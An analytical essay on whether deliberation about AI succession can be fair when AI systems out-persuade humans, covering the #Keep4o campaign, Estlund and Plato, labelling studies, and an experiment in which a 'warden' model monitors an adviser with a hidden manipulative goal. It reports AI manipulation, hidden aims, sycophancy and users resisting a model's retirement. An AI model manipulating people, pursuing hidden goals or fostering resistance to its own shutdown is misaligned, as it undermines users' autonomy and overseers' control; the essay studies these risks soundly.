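OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the whole campaign to keep the model, up to the end of March. Users cited their relationship with GPT-4o as a reason to keep it, but they also doubted that the replacement was adequate and that OpenAI had decided reasonably. Some of OpenAI's conduct added to the dispute. At the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and a member of its technical staff later called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

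*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model arguing for anything or wanting to survive. If a company trains a model to please people, some of them will grow fond of it and may then defend it. The studies of #Keep4o don't show whether GPT-4o encouraged anyone to campaign.

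The campaign, which failed, was about access to a product, and a user could support it without thinking that GPT-4o had any rights. But the power to switch an AI system off is one of the main things humans would give up in a succession, and many people opposed a company's use of that power on a fairly simple chatbot. Members of an assembly on succession who have used the same assistant for ten years might resist any rule that allowed humans to shut it down, and they might not think of this as a position on succession.

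### Persuasion and moral philosophy

Kulveit warns people to "beware confusion between progress on persuasion and progress on moral philosophy", and gives GPT-4o as an example. Some of its personas have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, and he doubts that this took much progress in philosophy. Later models will be more persuasive, so if they convince far more people that AI systems should inherit the future, that might be the only reason.

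The warning has a simple basis in probability. Suppose a deliberator thinks there is a 20% chance that succession would be good. A human speaker argues that it would be, and speakers like him convince 30% of listeners when their conclusion is true and 10% when it is false, because a bad case is harder to argue. If she finds herself convinced, and has nothing else to go on, the chance that he is right is

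(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.43.

Now suppose an AI convinces 90% of listeners when its conclusion is true and 88% when it is false. If she finds herself convinced by the AI, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.90) ÷ (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.88) ≈ 0.20,

almost exactly where she started. The AI is much more persuasive, so its success tells her much less. Progress in moral philosophy would widen the gap between the two percentages, whereas progress in persuasion alone can raise both and close it.

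The percentages are invented, and a listener usually doesn't have to rely only on feeling convinced, since she can check the steps of an argument and ask other people about them. Kulveit's warning is weakest where she can do that well, as with a claim about salaries. It is much stronger for succession, where an argument may depend on whether a machine can feel anything, which nobody knows how to check.

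A partial test is to have the same model argue both sides. If GPT-4o could lower people's concern for digital humans as easily as it raised it, the 12.5-point rise would mostly reflect the model's skill, and we could learn little from it about digital humans. The researchers ran the conversation in only one direction.

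## What makes a deliberation fair

A model that argued equally well for and against succession might still be more persuasive than any human who argued with it. Whether that would make a deliberation unfair depends on what fairness requires, which political philosophers disagree about. Some ask only that everyone gets an equal turn to speak. Others want everyone to have an equal opportunity to influence the result, or want people to influence one another only by giving reasons. Still others care most about whether the procedure tends to reach right answers. Humans already differ greatly in how persuasive they are, so we can apply these standards to familiar cases before considering ones that involve an AI.

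### The orator and the doctor

The oldest case comes from Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), in which Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric. Gorgias says he has often visited patients who refused medicine or surgery and, when their doctor couldn't persuade them, did so by rhetoric alone. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as physician, the assembly would choose the orator.

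In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Gorgias to admit that an orator can be more persuasive than a doctor about health only among people who know nothing about medicine. He later compares rhetoric to cookery and says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete to convince a group of boys that they understood healthy food, the doctor would starve.

The orator has the same skill in both of Gorgias's stories. In the first, he backs the doctor at the bedside, and the patient accepts treatment the patient presumably needs. In the second, he competes with a doctor before the assembly and becomes the city's physician, though he can't treat anyone.

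Other cases are closer to everyday life. A gifted speaker at a town meeting sways more of her neighbours than anyone else does. A virologist explains a vaccine to a panel of laypeople who can't check most of what she says. A landlord brings a lawyer to court against a tenant who can't afford one. Courts address the tenant's problem through equality of arms, a principle that European human rights law includes in the right to a fair trial. It requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent, but not that both sides have equally good lawyers.

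### Equal turns

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), the philosopher David Estlund describes a view on which a decision is legitimate because everyone had an equal, or at least fair, chance to present arguments before the vote. The state may enforce a legitimate decision, and people have some obligation to obey it even if they think it is mistaken.

Socrates asks for something similar. When Gorgias's follower Polus protests that he should be free to say as much as he likes, Socrates answers that he himself should then be free to walk away. He proposes that they take turns asking and answering questions, which protects the listener as well as the rival speaker.

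Equal time seems too lenient a test of fairness. All the cases pass it, including the tenant's, even though ten minutes won't help someone who doesn't know which facts matter in law. Equal turns also don't ensure equal words when an AI writes five times as much per turn as the other speaker.

Estlund's deeper objection is that if fairness between speakers were all that mattered, a coin flip would be as good as a vote. He imagines a group that deliberates properly and then picks at random among the options that still have any support. In an assembly that opposed succession by 60 to 40, this would give succession an even chance. Everyone's arguments would have been treated equally, yet hardly anybody would accept the result. People evidently expect deliberation to improve the decision as well as to treat the speakers alike.

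### Equal opportunity for influence

Estlund's *Political Quality* (2000) quotes several supporters of a more demanding standard before arguing against it. Jack Knight and James Johnson call for "equal opportunity of access to political influence", including equality in the resources that participants may use in deliberation. Thomas Christiano holds that justice requires equal resources to influence collective decisions. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* reports his further argument that groups with little voice in public debate are less likely to have their interests advanced, even if their votes count equally.

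By this standard, the tenant's case is unfair, and so is the virologist's if only one side can afford experts. The standard does not require everyone to end up with the same influence, since a person who chooses to stay at home has no complaint. The gifted speaker's case is harder to judge. Estlund points out that people also gain influence through social connections, good looks and skill in debate, so he takes the standard to mean only that wealth and social rank shouldn't give people more influence. On that reading, her advantage is fair. But people can pay Gorgias for lessons, and a skill that can be bought starts to resemble the landlord's advantage in having a lawyer.

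Estlund rejects even this narrower version. Its defenders often say that no unequal distribution of influence could be better for everyone, because nobody can have more influence unless someone else has less. Estlund replies that people also care about things other than influence. If the only way to equalise influence is to reduce the amount of discussion, decisions may get worse, and even the people with the least influence might have been better off with the inequality. He doesn't defend very large inequalities, which he thinks would also damage decisions.

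### Reasons alone

Jürgen Habermas held that in an ideal discussion only the "force of the better argument" should move people. Joshua Cohen, in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), developed a related ideal in which a decision is legitimate if free and equal people would agree to it after reasoning about the alternatives. Under these ideals, people with better reasons should have more influence. Few people object to that, and Estlund knows of no democratic theorist who regrets it.

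By this standard, the gifted speaker persuades fairly if her eloquence helps her neighbours see a good reason they would have missed, but not if they vote her way because they like how she speaks. The virologist's influence is fair as long as the panel understands her explanation and doesn't simply trust her title. The tenant loses unfairly if nobody states the best argument for him.

Gorgias's patient is a hard case for the standard. The doctor's reasons didn't persuade him, but Gorgias did, apparently through rhetoric. If so, the conversation fails the standard even though it left the patient better off. Gorgias might answer that he talked about the patient's fear of the knife, which the doctor had ignored, and that this gave the patient a reason too. Plato doesn't report what Gorgias said to the patient.

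It is hard to know when a real discussion meets this standard. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Crooked Timber, 2009) quotes Cohen as saying that Habermas's ideal and his own both assume away inequalities in power. So neither directly settles how to judge a discussion between unequal people. An observer would also need to know which argument was better, and she can't tell that from how many people changed their minds.

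### Right answers

Estlund thinks that anyone who wants the better reasons to win should also care about right answers. A procedure can favour better reasons only if some reasons are better whatever the procedure concludes. If some are, we can ask how often the procedure reaches the right answer.

His own proposal, epistemic proceduralism, requires a fair procedure that all reasonable citizens could accept as better than chance, and better than any alternative, at finding right answers. A decision can be wrong and still have authority, so a losing minority doesn't have to believe that the majority was right.

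Estlund also denies that this would justify rule by experts. Reasonable citizens may refuse to give up their moral judgement on important matters to anyone, or, as he puts it, to "this person or that thing". The virologist's panel should therefore listen closely to what she says about the vaccine but decide for itself whether to make it compulsory.

Gorgias's rhetoric leads people toward the right answer at the bedside but away from it in the assembly, so whether his skill is acceptable depends on how often orators side with people who know the subject. Socrates doubts that they reliably do, since an orator needs only to seem knowledgeable. He adds that nobody could teach a large crowd about such important matters in a short time, which suggests that a crowd with more time might do better.

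None of these standards depends on whether participants feel that the process was fair, and participants can be wrong about that. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) showed 181 people decisions that went against their stated preferences. Participants who could explore a chart of other people's predicted positions and hear recordings of those people talking about their lives judged the decisions more legitimate than participants who couldn't. Such a tool could help people accept losing a fair vote, but it might also lead them to accept an unfair one.

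### Rules that favour one way of talking

The political scientist Lynn Sanders thought that ideals of deliberation could be unfair. In passages of "Against Deliberation" (1997) that Peter Levine quotes, she observes that some citizens are better than others at putting their arguments in "rational, reasonable terms". They therefore seem to be deliberating already, and acting more democratically than people who speak in other ways. A rule that everyone must argue calmly from general principles suits people whose schooling taught them to argue that way, even though it applies equally to all.

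The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted to widen what counts as a contribution to deliberation. According to Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy*, she would add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument, because they help people who share little understanding talk to each other. She would probably have judged Gorgias's use of rhetoric to persuade patients less harshly than Socrates does.

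Changing the rules may not be enough to make a deliberation fair. In *Inequality is Always in the Room*, Lupia and Norton (2017) argue that people read meaning into one another's bodies and imagined backgrounds, and so bring inequalities into a discussion even when they are trying to reduce them.

In a debate about succession, the approved style of argument could exclude a whole position. Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, describes theorists who want citizens to set aside local loyalties and particular affiliations and look for what they have in common. Somebody could call loyalty to humanity a particular affiliation, and *Why I am not a successionist* rests on that loyalty. An assembly that accepted only impartial reasons would exclude the essay's main objection, and a successionist who talked about spreading consciousness through the universe would not have to answer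 it.

AI systems are very good at the approved style. W. Russell Neuman notes in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that developers' training can favour a restrained institutional vocabulary that acknowledges every perspective and recommends compromise. Opening the debate to stories might not help human speakers much, since the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments often used stories and were still less persuasive than the AI. But Young wanted people to understand one another, and persuasive effect doesn't measure that.

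### An AI at the table

The standards differ most clearly when we compare ways an AI could take part. In this table, the AI argues for succession and takes as many turns as a human opponent. The verdicts are inferences, because none of these philosophers was writing about AI participants.

| AI participant | Equal turns | Equal opportunity | Reasons alone | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes without limit; every claim is true and relevant | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Doubtful if it leaves out the other side's best reasons |
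| Writes without limit; one claim in six is false | Fair | Unfair | Unfair where false claims persuade | Worse |
| Keeps to human pace and length | Fair | Roughly fair | Depends on its claims | Fairer contest, but less information |

The standards lead to the most different judgments about the truthful AI with no limits. If only reasons matter, it is close to an ideal participant, and objecting to it is like objecting that a teacher explains too well. If equal opportunity matters, no human can compete with it on equal terms, since even champion debaters didn't catch up after coaching. The narrower version, which objects only to the influence of wealth and rank, is less clear. When a faction pays for a persuasive model, its advantage resembles the landlord's lawyer. But the skill of an AI speaking for itself is closer to a talent, though one that no human could be born with.

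Slowing the AI down removed its lead over the debaters, but its listeners reported learning less, which is the trade-off Estlund warned about. Estlund could accept some inequality to keep the extra information. But his argument assumes that more discussion generally improves decisions, which is doubtful when an AI makes claims faster than anyone can check them.

Fair deliberation may also require sincerity. Bachtiger and Beste describe a classic conception of deliberation in which speakers sincerely seek understanding rather than simply pursuing strategic goals. An AI instructed to win people over fails this test even if everything it writes is true. The landlord's lawyer fails it too, which is one reason courts give the decision to a judge who isn't trying to win. It is less clear what sincerity would mean for an AI adviser without a side to promote, or how a deliberator could check for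 it.

### Scattered and concentrated advantages

If eloquence is so unequal among humans, why don't we think that gifted speakers make most human decisions unfair? Part of the answer is that they are usually on both sides. Suppose an assembly has ten gifted speakers, each as likely to favour one side as the other. The chance that all ten end up on the same side is

2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002.

About one debate in nine is split eight to two or worse. But the next debate may well be lopsided the other way, and no group loses every time merely because it lacks good speakers.

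Human eloquence is sometimes concentrated in one group, as Sanders's criticism implies. When parliaments of educated, propertied men debated whether poor people or women should vote, the better-educated group was also the one whose power was at stake. Estlund notes that people have often used claims about who judges best to justify denying others a formal say. These suffrage debates are the closest human precedent for a debate on succession in which AI systems are the strongest speakers. Most people now think they were unfair, although many of the men disagreed with each other and some argued for giving up their monopoly.

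An example shows why concentration matters to someone who mainly wants right answers. Suppose that with evenly matched speakers an assembly reaches the right answer on succession 70% of the time, and that a much stronger advocate adds 25 percentage points to the chances of the side it supports. If the advocate is equally likely to support the right side or the wrong one, the assembly is right

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

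of the time, just as before. Now suppose that the advocate always supports succession. If succession would be good, the assembly approves it 95% of the time. If it would be bad, the assembly still approves it 55% of the time, compared with 30% when the speakers were evenly matched. In that situation the assembly would do better to flip a coin.

If succession is as likely to be good as bad, the assembly still gets the right answer 70% of the time on average, but this average doesn't show the change in the kind of mistake it makes. It rejects a good succession only 5% of the time and approves a bad one 55% of the time. A later assembly could correct a mistaken rejection, but it might be unable to correct a mistaken approval. A vote against succession would be unusually good evidence that succession would be bad, because such a vote is nine times as likely when succession would be bad (45%)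 as when it would be good (5%).

### Can a kind be a party?

Equality of arms applies to parties in a case, such as a landlord and a tenant, each with an interest in the outcome. Humans and AI systems may not be parties in this sense. Humans disagree about succession, and Moravec, Sutton and Shiller all argue for it. Pettit, in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, distinguishes a team of deliberators from a deliberative team, and humanity looks more like a team of deliberators, whose members each make up their own minds. The same may be true of AI systems unless they start to coordinate.

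Neuman argues that a language model may not be a party to human disputes, because it has no class, nationality or childhood and doesn't suffer when taxes rise. Its judgements might therefore draw on many human standpoints without belonging to any of them. He adds that a model may still reflect the interests of the institutions that built it. His argument is somewhat convincing about taxation but much less so about succession, because the outcome of that decision would determine how much power AI systems have.

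Neuman also proposes asking whether a model's principles still hold when the identities of the affected groups change. An assembly could adapt this by asking a model whether a less capable kind should hand its future to a more capable one, first with humans as the less capable kind and then with AI systems in that position. If the answers differed, the model would need to explain why. Passing the test wouldn't prove the model was impartial, since it might have learned to give matching answers.

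AI systems can hold a persuasive advantage even if they don't act as a single party. If most of them leaned the same way because they had learned from similar data, humans who disagreed would face much the same pressure as if the systems had agreed on a plan. The deliberation would then be less fair to the humans' side of the question, even though nobody represented AI systems as a group.

Treating AI systems as a party also raises a difficulty for humans. *When is Deliberation Democratic?* (2016) holds that powers such as voting are democratic when the people affected by decisions have them and can use them on equal and equitable terms. If AI systems have interests, succession would affect them too, yet in an assembly of humans only one side of the dispute could vote. Humans could hardly object to the AI's greater eloquence without acknowledging their own greater power. If AI systems have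 no interests, a human-only vote is not unfair to them, but much of the case that they deserve to succeed humanity is also lost.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter describes a dilemma about political equality. A weak equality requirement leaves participants unequal in practice, while a strong one settles too much before the deliberation begins. The dilemma is acute for an assembly on succession because it would have to decide at the start whether AI systems count as equals, which is a large part of what it is meant to discuss.

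AI systems might also disagree with each other. If equally capable systems argued for and against succession in roughly equal numbers, both sides would share the AI advantage, and the example of the lopsided assembly would no longer apply. Human speakers would still have less influence than AI systems in both camps. Anyone who cares about equal opportunity could object that humans would be mostly an audience for a debate about their own future, though someone who wants only the best reasons to win might not mind.

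The systems would have to disagree about whether AI should succeed humanity at all. Systems that argued only over whether a handover should take twenty years or a hundred would leave opponents of any handover without a strong advocate. The source of the disagreement would also matter. Telling a model to oppose succession is useful, but it doesn't show what the model would suggest to someone who asks for neutral advice. Models that share a lean towards AI, as those in the salary tests did, could disagree about many things without correcting that lean.

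## Correcting for a stronger advocate

If an assembly on succession cannot find equally strong advocates for both sides, its members could still allow for the difference, much as a juror allows for a brilliant barrister. They would give less weight to having been convinced by the stronger advocate, because an advocate that good would often have convinced them of something false.

### How much to discount

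The calculation used earlier to test Kulveit's warning also gives the size of the discount. The same deliberator, who thinks there is a 20% chance that succession would be good, hears either of two new invented advocates argue that it would be. The human convinces 60% of listeners when his conclusion is true and 30% when it is false, so if he convinces her, her estimate should rise to 33%. The AI convinces 90% when its conclusion is true and 80% when it is false, so if it convinces her, her estimate should rise only to 22%, even if its case seemed much better to her.

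She would learn more if the AI failed to convince her. It fails to convince 10% of listeners when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, so if she still disagrees at the end, her estimate should fall to 11%.

Hearing from several AI systems may add little. If ten equally persuasive systems had reached their conclusions independently and all of them convinced her, her estimate should rise to 45%. But if they had learned from similar data and would either all have convinced her or all have failed to, her estimate should stay at 22%.

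The arithmetic is easy, but the deliberator doesn't know the percentages. To find out how often an AI convinces people of falsehoods about succession, researchers would need a set of similar questions with known answers, and there isn't one. If the AI convinced only 45% of listeners when its conclusion was false, it would deserve as much weight as the campaigner, and ignoring it would waste good evidence. To discount the AI's argument, she would also have to put the chance at 22% just when the case for succession seems overwhelming.

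### Arguments that a listener can check

A listener doesn't need to discount an argument that she can check step by step. If an AI gives her a proof in which every line follows from earlier ones by rules she knows, the theorem is true however persuasive the AI is.

In the debate on succession, a listener can check some of an AI's claims but not others. An AI defending Shiller's argument about land and energy, for example, might calculate how many artificial minds one power station could run. The listener could check the calculation but not the assumption that those minds would feel anything, so she should discount only that assumption.

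Checking helps less when an argument weighs considerations against each other. She could confirm every item in a list of benefits and still not notice that the AI had left out a serious drawback. She also can't check dozens of claims during a short conversation, but she could check a few at random. If three claims in ten were false, about the rate in the conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expected to persuade most, checking five would give her an 83% chance of finding at least one false claim. If she found one, she could trust the rest less.

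Asking an AI to justify its answer is a poor substitute for checking it. Steven Randazzo, quoted by MIT Sloan, co-wrote a paper on what he calls "persuasion bombing", in which a language model argues for its answer with escalating rhetoric. The person who should be checking the answer may then accept it because they are convinced or worn out.

### Refusing to be moved

A deliberator who can't check an argument could ignore it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose theories about ancient history historians reject, and finding him obviously right. The critics then seemed obviously right too, until Alexander read the replies to them. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, so finding one convincing was almost no evidence that it was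 true, and he should keep the belief he started with. In the example above, the two percentages would then be equal, so her estimate would stay at 20%.

Alexander doesn't want everyone to think this way. He is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, because they are the ones who can discover that an accepted belief is wrong.

He could rely on the consensus of historians about ancient history, but there is no comparable consensus on succession. A deliberator who ignored every clever argument about it would fall back on her earlier opinion or on keeping humans in charge. This default seems cautious because a later generation could still hand over power, but ignoring arguments wouldn't stop a gradual handover that nobody had chosen, and it might lead her to ignore the warnings against one. The same habit would have protected many old injustices. A comfortable citizen in 1800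 could have dismissed the case against slavery as clever talk, and if artificial minds matter as much as Shiller assumes, dismissing his case for succession might be a similar mistake.

### Judging the speaker

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests how a novice who can't check everything can still choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at how well each expert answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified assessors think of each, what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before.

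Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow the arguments may still notice when one expert keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. An AI that answers in under a second would look like the better expert whether or not it was.

Agreement among experts helps only if they are somewhat independent. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his word, and much the same may be true of several AI systems with similar training. Credentials are only as reliable as whoever awards them, and it isn't clear who could certify good judgement about succession. The interests involved give a deliberator reason for suspicion, since the AI might gain power from the decision and its maker might gain money.

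A track record is often the best evidence of an expert's reliability. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. AI systems may build excellent records on questions that can be checked this way, and people could reasonably trust them more on the factual parts of the debate. But no AI has a record of judging whether a species should hand over its future, and success at prediction is weak evidence of skill at making that judgment.

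### What happens when people know it is an AI

People can't discount an AI's persuasion unless they know an AI is behind it, so labels are an obvious start. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and they told the rest nothing about the author.

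Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. These results are consistent with people discounting AI-labeled messages slightly, but not heavily.

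Some earlier studies found that people rated messages lower when they were labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, much of the earlier work asked people how credible or good a message was. A reader can rate a text lower because it came from an AI and still change her mind after reading it.

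Labelling a chatbot as AI may do little because people already know it is one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot campaigning for a policy. Afterwards, 98% to 99% knew it was an AI, whether or not they had seen a label. Participants' views moved 12.6 points towards the policy without a label and 13.1 points with one.

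A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, although it was the same chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated a reduction on all 60 policy issues, so people may have discounted the chatbot as a whole instead of picking out its weaker arguments. (Their method pulls the estimates for single issues towards the average, so this is less striking than it sounds.)

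Halving the effect may not be the right discount. The instructions told people that the chatbot wanted to persuade them, but not how often it would have succeeded with a false claim. Disclosure might also become less effective as people got used to it, and it depends on the campaign telling the truth. The more basic difficulty for succession is that an adviser with a slight bias left over from its training has no secret instructions to publish, so the kind of disclosure that worked in this experiment wouldn't be possible.

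People who distrust an AI may still be swayed by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Those who saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it a little less, but they were about as sure that they were in the right as people without the warning, and no more willing to make amends.

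*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect among shoppers. When the researchers explained how the AI had steered them towards certain products, purchases fell by 5.0 percentage points among people who had seen a disclosure label throughout. Purchases fell by almost the same amount among people who hadn't seen one, so those who had seen the label had apparently learned very little from it.

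People sometimes dismiss an AI because it disagrees with them, whether or not it is reliable. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study in which 482 Americans considered dilemmas such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. Participants became more confident in their choice when a chatbot agreed with it, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed, and they found the disagreeing chatbot more machine-like. That result came from a single AI response about personal life, and AI persuaders have done far better in longer conversations about policy. Succession is partly a policy question, but it also touches people's sense of who they are, so they might either dismiss an AI's arguments about it or be persuaded by them.

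Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who are familiar with how AI models work are less easily persuaded by them. Teaching an assembly's members how models work before the debate may therefore help, although people who already know may be harder to persuade for other reasons.

### Arguing back

Listeners may also lower their guard when they talk with an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes his team's experiments, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. The researchers told some that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first opinion. People who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed less, used words like "but" and "however" less often, and changed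 their minds more.

Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, thinks people argue partly for the satisfaction of changing someone's mind. Participants thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. But arguing is also how people come up with reasons for their own view, so those who argued less defended it less well.

Three changes shrank or removed the AI's persuasive advantage. Participants argued more when the researchers told them the AI could change its mind or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage also disappeared when participants read a one-way message.

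Other experiments haven't found that believing a partner is an AI makes people easier to persuade. Goel's *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes her study in which everyone talked with ChatGPT about a false or unsupported political belief. People changed their beliefs more when they thought their partner was a human expert, but not when they knew it was ChatGPT. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognise the AI as an AI. The topics may explain the difference. People can easily think of reasons to exercise in the evening, so it matters whether they bother to do so, but few can defend a false belief about an election in detail.

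Succession is closer to a matter of opinion, so the effect may well appear there. An assembly could easily ask its members to try to change the AI's mind. But arguing back protects whatever view a member started with, and part of deliberating is to stop defending one's first opinion for a while and listen. Telling a member that the AI can change its mind helps only if it does so for good reasons. A model that gave in to please her would make her more confident in her view without testing it.

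### A second AI that watches the first

If listeners can't correct well for a stronger advocate by themselves, someone else could warn them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI's advice, such as which candidate to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could warn them privately but couldn't block anything.

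The warden cut the AI's rate of achieving its hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. The drop was largest for the investment, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, where the 19-point drop was not statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of trade-offs for steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated honest advice about average returns as suspicious. Both errors would matter in a debate on succession, which consists largely of trade-offs. Fear of the worst outcome is a main argument against succession, so a warden that encouraged this fear would be helping that side.

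Warnings need discounting too. In simulations where language models played the listeners, wardens issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings when the AI had a hidden goal. If a warning is about twice as likely when an adviser is manipulative, a deliberator who had put the chance of manipulation at 20% should raise it to 33% after a warning, which justifies more care but is far from proof.

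The deeper problem is that the warden is itself a language model. In the experiment with people, the manipulator and the warden were both versions of Google's Gemini. If members can't trust one AI to advise them about succession, it is hard to see why they should trust another to tell them when the first is misleading them. Adding a third AI to watch the second would raise the same question.

Part of this regress may be less serious than it looks. In the simulations, the AI reached its hidden goal 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with wardens as capable as the manipulator. So a warden doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches. An assembly might use a small, simple model that outsiders could study closely.

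A weak warden doesn't help if it shares the adviser's bias. The researchers gave the manipulator an explicit goal, and the warden could look for signs of it. But if the adviser and the warden had both learned that handing work to AI is normally sensible, neither would see anything odd in advice that assumed it. Suppose one warden misses a bias 20% of the time. Three wardens would all miss it only 0.8% of the time if their misses were independent, but 20% of the time if they always missed the same cases. So the chain of AI checkers has to end in something other than AI, such as a group of people with differing views who read a public record of the conversations. That is slow, and the readers would need help if the record ran to millions of words.

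Organisers could also set AI advocates against each other, since anyone persuaded in one direction is likely to meet persuasion in the other, as Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive*. But humans would still be mostly an audience, and the method fails if both advocates lean the same way.

### Limits on speed and length

Rules can help members who don't notice that an AI is swaying them. The rule with the best evidence limits how fast and how much an AI writes. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this limit erased the AI's lead over elite debaters, while coaching the debaters did not. Listeners stayed for about as many turns with the limited AI as with the unrestricted one (6.4 against 6.5), so the limit didn't bore them into leaving.

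An AI that only matched elite debaters would still be about twice as persuasive as a typical assembly member. The coached debaters moved listeners by 9.7 points, while ordinary people moved them by 4.7. A much tighter limit might make the AI only as persuasive as a typical member, but nobody has tested one, and even the limit that researchers did test left listeners feeling that they had learned less.

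A limit on each conversation doesn't limit how many conversations an AI can have. A human spending 14 minutes with each of 1,000 members would need about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks, while an AI could talk with all of them at once in 14 minutes. A fair limit would have to cover the total across all conversations. Organisers could enforce that on an assembly's own system, but not on the assistants that members use at home.

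### One text for everyone

Organisers could instead limit the AI to a single public text that every member reads. Anyone who spotted an error could point it out to everybody. The rule would also stop the AI from replying instantly, and in the experiments Tomaino describes, people were no more open to a one-way message from an AI than to one from a person.

The evidence on how much persuasive force this rule removes is mixed. In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, Petrova (2026) reports research in which conversations worked no better than a single basic argument, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation added about three points to the effect of a 200-word message. A single text can also be very persuasive, as the 9.7-point rise in the labelling experiment shows. The rule would probably reduce the AI's advantage over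 human writers without making the AI unpersuasive, and most of the rule's value would come from letting opponents answer the text that everyone had read.

A fixed text disadvantages people who need an explanation that suits them. A member who doesn't understand a paragraph about consciousness couldn't ask what it means, and a text that works for philosophers may confuse everyone else. One remedy is to let members question the AI in public, where everyone can read the answers, although people who are embarrassed to ask would still be at a disadvantage.

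### Stages without AI

An assembly on succession could also keep AI out of part of its process. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into collecting people's views, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis, and proposes that AI help at every stage while people reach the conclusions themselves. The assembly could be stricter and keep AI out of the first stage, so that members choose the question and write down their opinions before an assistant suggests any.

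No experiment has compared an assembly that had an AI-free stage with one that didn't. Studies of writing assistants give indirect support for such a stage, since people who saw suggestions covered fewer topics than people who wrote alone. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among listeners who knew little about an issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. If knowledge causes the difference, studying first would protect members a little, though most of the AI's lead would remain.

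Written opinions from before the AI arrived would also show how far members' views moved afterwards. If organisers let a random half of the members consult the AI a month before the rest, they could compare the two halves to estimate the AI's effect on this question. In an assembly of 100, chance differences between the halves would hide all but a very large effect, so the test would need many more people.

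Stages without AI take longer and favour people who already write and argue well. Members who rely on AI to translate or to put their thoughts into clear prose would lose that help when the assembly sets its agenda. Barring AI from the whole decision would end its persuasive advantage in meetings, but it would also deprive members of information and help, and nobody could enforce the ban once they went home.

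### Waiting and voting again

Because the effect of a conversation fades, an assembly could wait a while between hearing from an AI and voting. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of a chatbot's persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. The fading seems to slow over time. If the effect kept halving every month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.2 points in half a year, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points left after five to ten months.

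An article in the magazine Reason describes conversations with AI that reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. Those conversations dealt with facts that people could look up, so persuasion that rests on checkable evidence may fade more slowly. That would make delay a useful filter, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

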